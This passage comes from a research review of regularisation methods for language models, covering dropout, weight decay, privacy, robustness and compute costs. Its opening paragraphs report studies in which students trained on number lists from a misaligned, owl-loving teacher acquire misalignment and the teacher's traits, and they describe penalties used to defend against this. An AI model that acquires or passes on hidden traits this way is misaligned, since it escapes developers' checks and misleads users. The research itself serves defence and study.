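Information about one harmful concept can help against related ones. Kaczér and colleagues used models misaligned by legal, medical and security advice to help choose safe data, which reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.0% to 0.3%. This probably works only if different kinds of misbehaviour share something. A penalty on general malice would be unlikely to stop a model from acquiring an unrelated trait, such as a fondness for owls.

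Liu and colleagues knew to ask about owls because they had written the teacher's instruction. A developer who received the same number lists from someone else would see no mention of animals and would have to guess which traits to test. The developer could penalise several traits at once. When a teacher was both evil and fond of owls, a joint penalty cut the student's misaligned answers from 43% to zero and its preference for owls from 21% to 1.7%. Liu and colleagues say that controlling large numbers of traits, or traits that nobody has thought to specify, remains an open problem.

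## What capability is lost?

A penalty aimed at unwanted concepts can spare most useful ones, but general methods such as dropout and weight decay weaken both. Average accuracy shows only part of this loss, because it can stay high while a model loses rare facts or gets worse at tasks with many necessary conditions. Some methods also multiply the computation needed for training or prediction.

### Dropout in a single pass

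Developers often train large language models in a single pass through the training text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* tested dropout in this setting on BERT-base, which fills in masked words, and on two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on new text, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and were slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates made the results worse. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was still worse than not using it at all.

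Stored facts were also easier to replace in the BERT models trained without dropout, with one of the two editing methods tested. The proposed explanation is that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of each fact, though the study didn't look for these copies.

Very small models may be an exception. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found in *STLM Engineering Report* that dropout might help models with fewer than 100 million parameters even when data were plentiful.

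### Strong regularisation for repeated text

The opposite advice applies when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens and put no limit on computation. With the usual settings, too many passes through the data or too many parameters raised the loss on new text. The best weight decay for their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Once they had tuned weight decay for each size, larger models always did better. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models helped further:

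| Training recipe | Best loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 |

The last three figures are extrapolations. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched what the usual recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

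These findings are compatible with the dropout study because regularisation mainly prevents memorisation, which only lowers the training loss if the same text comes back. In a single pass, the loss on each document measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen, so learning an accidental detail of that document doesn't help later. If the model trains on the document 16 times, learning that detail can lower the loss the next 15 times. Dropout therefore has little memorisation to prevent in single-pass training, but it still weakens real interactions, and more data does not reduce that effect.

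A formula from Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, supports this explanation. They tuned models with 30 to 398 million parameters and found that the best weight decay was proportional to

N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87

where N is the number of parameters, R the number of passes and U the number of different tokens. Doubling the passes raises the best weight decay by about 60%, while doubling the amount of different text lowers it by about 45%.

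Dropout also becomes useful when the training text repeats. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the same 3 billion tokens 120 times. Average accuracy on six tests was 46.8% with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 50.0% with a weight decay of 0.5, and 51.3% with the usual weight decay plus 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers. A dropout rate of 50% was too high.

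Randomly masking the input can add to the benefit of strong weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both the original text and a copy with random words masked. Because the model still learned from complete inputs, it should be less likely to lose concepts that depend on many words at once. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, masking lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with somewhat more data, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

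That small average gain combines large changes in both directions. The loss fell by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens but rose by at least 1 on 5.4%. The largest improvements were often on common words that followed unusual text, such as rare names or broken fragments. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements in detail but not the cases where the loss rose, which would show more about what regularisation removes.

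### Weight decay before fine-tuning

A model's loss after pretraining doesn't fully predict how well it will learn later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning and other tasks.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, weight decay of 0.5 to 1.0 gave the lowest pretraining loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 was best, and raising it to 0.3 increased the loss from 2.609 to 2.621. Yet the model trained with 0.3 did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1 after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Even the model trained with 1.0, which had a loss of 2.706, did better than the one trained with 0.1.

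Stronger weight decay also made it easier for a linear classifier to predict a text's topic or sentiment from the model's activations. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can then build on features that are already accessible. They did not test whether such models also learn harmful behaviour more easily, which would matter for the defences in the previous section.

The single-pass explanation fits weight decay less well than it fits dropout, given weight decay's advantage on new tasks. Weight decay also changes how far each update moves the weights relative to their size, so it can help even without repeated data. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) reports a small benefit from using it only briefly. Models with 162 million parameters had strong weight decay for the first 10% of training. Their final loss on web text was 0.011 lower than with weak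 weight decay throughout, and they made similar gains on mathematics, code and multilingual text.

### Rare facts and arithmetic

Weight decay also gradually erases what a model learned from any one example. In a common form, each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update made 100,000 steps ago has shrunk to 5% of its original size. With λ = 1, almost nothing remains. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) proposes that models forget single examples at least this quickly. A common fact survives because new examples keep reinforcing it, which doesn't happen for a fact that appeared only once.

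Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to estimate which abilities depend on rarely used weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single example and 0 on the rest, their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1. The second direction looks flat on average, even though the loss on that single example rises very sharply along it.

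Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated average curvature from the activations entering a layer and the gradients leaving it. In three layers, they kept the weight components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removed the others. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

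| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or whether precise calculation depends on weights with few other uses.

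This was an edit to a finished model. A model trained with regularisation from the start might learn arithmetic in a more widely shared form, as the small networks trained with weight decay did for modular addition.

Still, Bayesian training could put similar pressure on rare facts. Suppose each of the two directions above is a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior, and H is its curvature summed over all the examples. The variational objective is then lowest when the weight's variance is

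σ² = 1/(H + 1)

This noise adds Hσ²/2 to the total loss, which is about 0.5 for each weight. For the shared weight, the increase is spread over many examples and comes to 0.0005 per example. For the rare weight, the whole increase falls on one example and typically lowers the probability of its correct answer by about 40%. Average accuracy would barely change.

Differentially private training applies much stronger pressure by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the total, so that no single example can influence the model much. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With a moderate amount of noise, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times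 in all. With more noise, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

Google trained a model with 1 billion parameters with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation of training text. The model answered only 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the private model scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so the loss is larger than it looks. The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap.

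A model that lacks a fact may state something false instead of leaving it out. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were accurate, compared with 50.3% for a larger ordinary model trained on the same mixture of data. A confident false statement about a rare drug interaction could be worse than saying nothing about it.

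### Skills that need many conditions

The most direct evidence on complex skills still comes from Lengerich and colleagues' experiments on small networks, where the best dropout rate was lower when the true rule involved more variables. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on language models. It would take models that differ only in regularisation and compare them on tasks with two, three, four or more necessary conditions.

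Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss such a loss, because a small drop in accuracy on simple questions can mean a much larger drop on complex ones. If a model checks each condition correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-condition task right about 90% of the time. If regularisation lowers accuracy on each condition to 98%, accuracy on the whole task falls to about 82%.

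The indirect evidence is more encouraging, but limited. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, dropout helped most on LAMBADA, where a model must use a whole passage to predict its last word. It raised accuracy from 44.1% to 56.6%. The model without dropout had badly overfitted after 120 passes through the training data, so this result shows that dropout can be better than severe memorisation, but doesn't establish that it leaves complex skills intact.

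Merullo and colleagues' edit also suggests that the number of inputs a skill combines is a poor guide to whether the model will keep it. The edited model kept its ability to evaluate Boolean expressions, in which several values and operators jointly determine the answer, but lost much of its ability to add two-digit numbers. I think how widely a model uses the relevant weights probably matters more here.

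### Accuracy against robustness

A classifier that resists deliberate attacks may have to give up brittle features that are useful on ordinary data. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One robust feature matches the label 90% of the time, and an attacker can't change it. There are also 100 independent brittle features, each with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1. Each predicts the label only weakly, but their sum has mean 30y and standard deviation 10, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts the mean of each brittle feature by 0.6, from 0.3y to −0.3y, the sign of the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time.

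Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. After the attack, an example of class +1 with a correct robust feature looks the same as an ordinary example of class −1 with a misleading one, so the classifier has to treat them alike. The robust feature is correct nine times as often as it is misleading, so for each percentage point of ordinary accuracy the classifier loses, it can gain at most nine points under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore be at most 9% accurate under attack. Relying on the robust feature alone gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

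More data can't remove this trade-off, because it holds even for a classifier built from the exact probabilities. A larger network might reduce it by learning a better robust feature. If that feature were correct 99% of the time, a classifier using it could reach 99% accuracy with or without an attack.

Real robust classifiers do pay a substantial price. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 published models trained to resist attacks, most of them by adversarial training, with ordinary classifiers. For 90 of them, there was a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture:

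| Images and largest allowed change | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 7.9 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 4.0 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 14.0 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

The last column covers all 186 models. The loss of capability on ImageNet may be greater than measured, because the ordinary networks in that comparison used their original training recipes, and newer recipes produce better networks.

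By 2024, when the data end, the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary classifiers had narrowed but not closed. In their best year, robust models averaged 93.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 77.4% on ImageNet, compared with records of 99.5% and 91.0%. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points for models tested against changes of limited total size and 4.3 points for models tested against limited changes to each pixel value. The system with the 4.3-point gap combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

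Increasing model size seems to improve robustness only gradually. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in image model size lowered attack success rates by about 13 percentage points. These attacks were mostly random changes, masks and corruptions, which are much weaker than attacks designed for a particular network.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to benefit from it. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

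### The cost in computation

The table below gives the approximate amount of computation each method needs relative to ordinary training and prediction. These estimates are based on the number of passes through the network, so actual running times will differ.

| Method | Training step | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, dropout or input noise | 1× | 1× |
| Extra loss on masked text | 2× | 1× |
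| Sharpness-aware training | 2× | 1× |
| Variational network, ten samples at prediction | 1× | 10× |
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5× |
| Adversarial training, ten attack steps | 11× | 1× |

A mean-field variational network also has twice as many parameters to train, because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. Predicting with only the mean weights takes no more compute than usual, but it omits the averaging that weakened complex concepts in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

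Distillation can remove most of the computation an ensemble needs at prediction time. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters each into a single model of that size, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Training still requires all eight models and the text they generate for the new one.

Baron and colleagues estimated when an ensemble becomes a better use of computation than a larger model or more passes through the data. With 100 million unique training tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A single pass with one parameter for every 20 tokens, a common rule for efficient training, would take about 3 × 10¹⁵. Ensembling becomes worthwhile only when developers can use several thousand times that much computation on the same text.

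Adversarial training does not increase the compute needed for each prediction, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that using even more compute during training can allow a smaller network, which needs less to run.

Private training can take a lot of compute even when each step is simple, because it needs very large batches to average out the noise. VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, was trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That is roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of its dataset.
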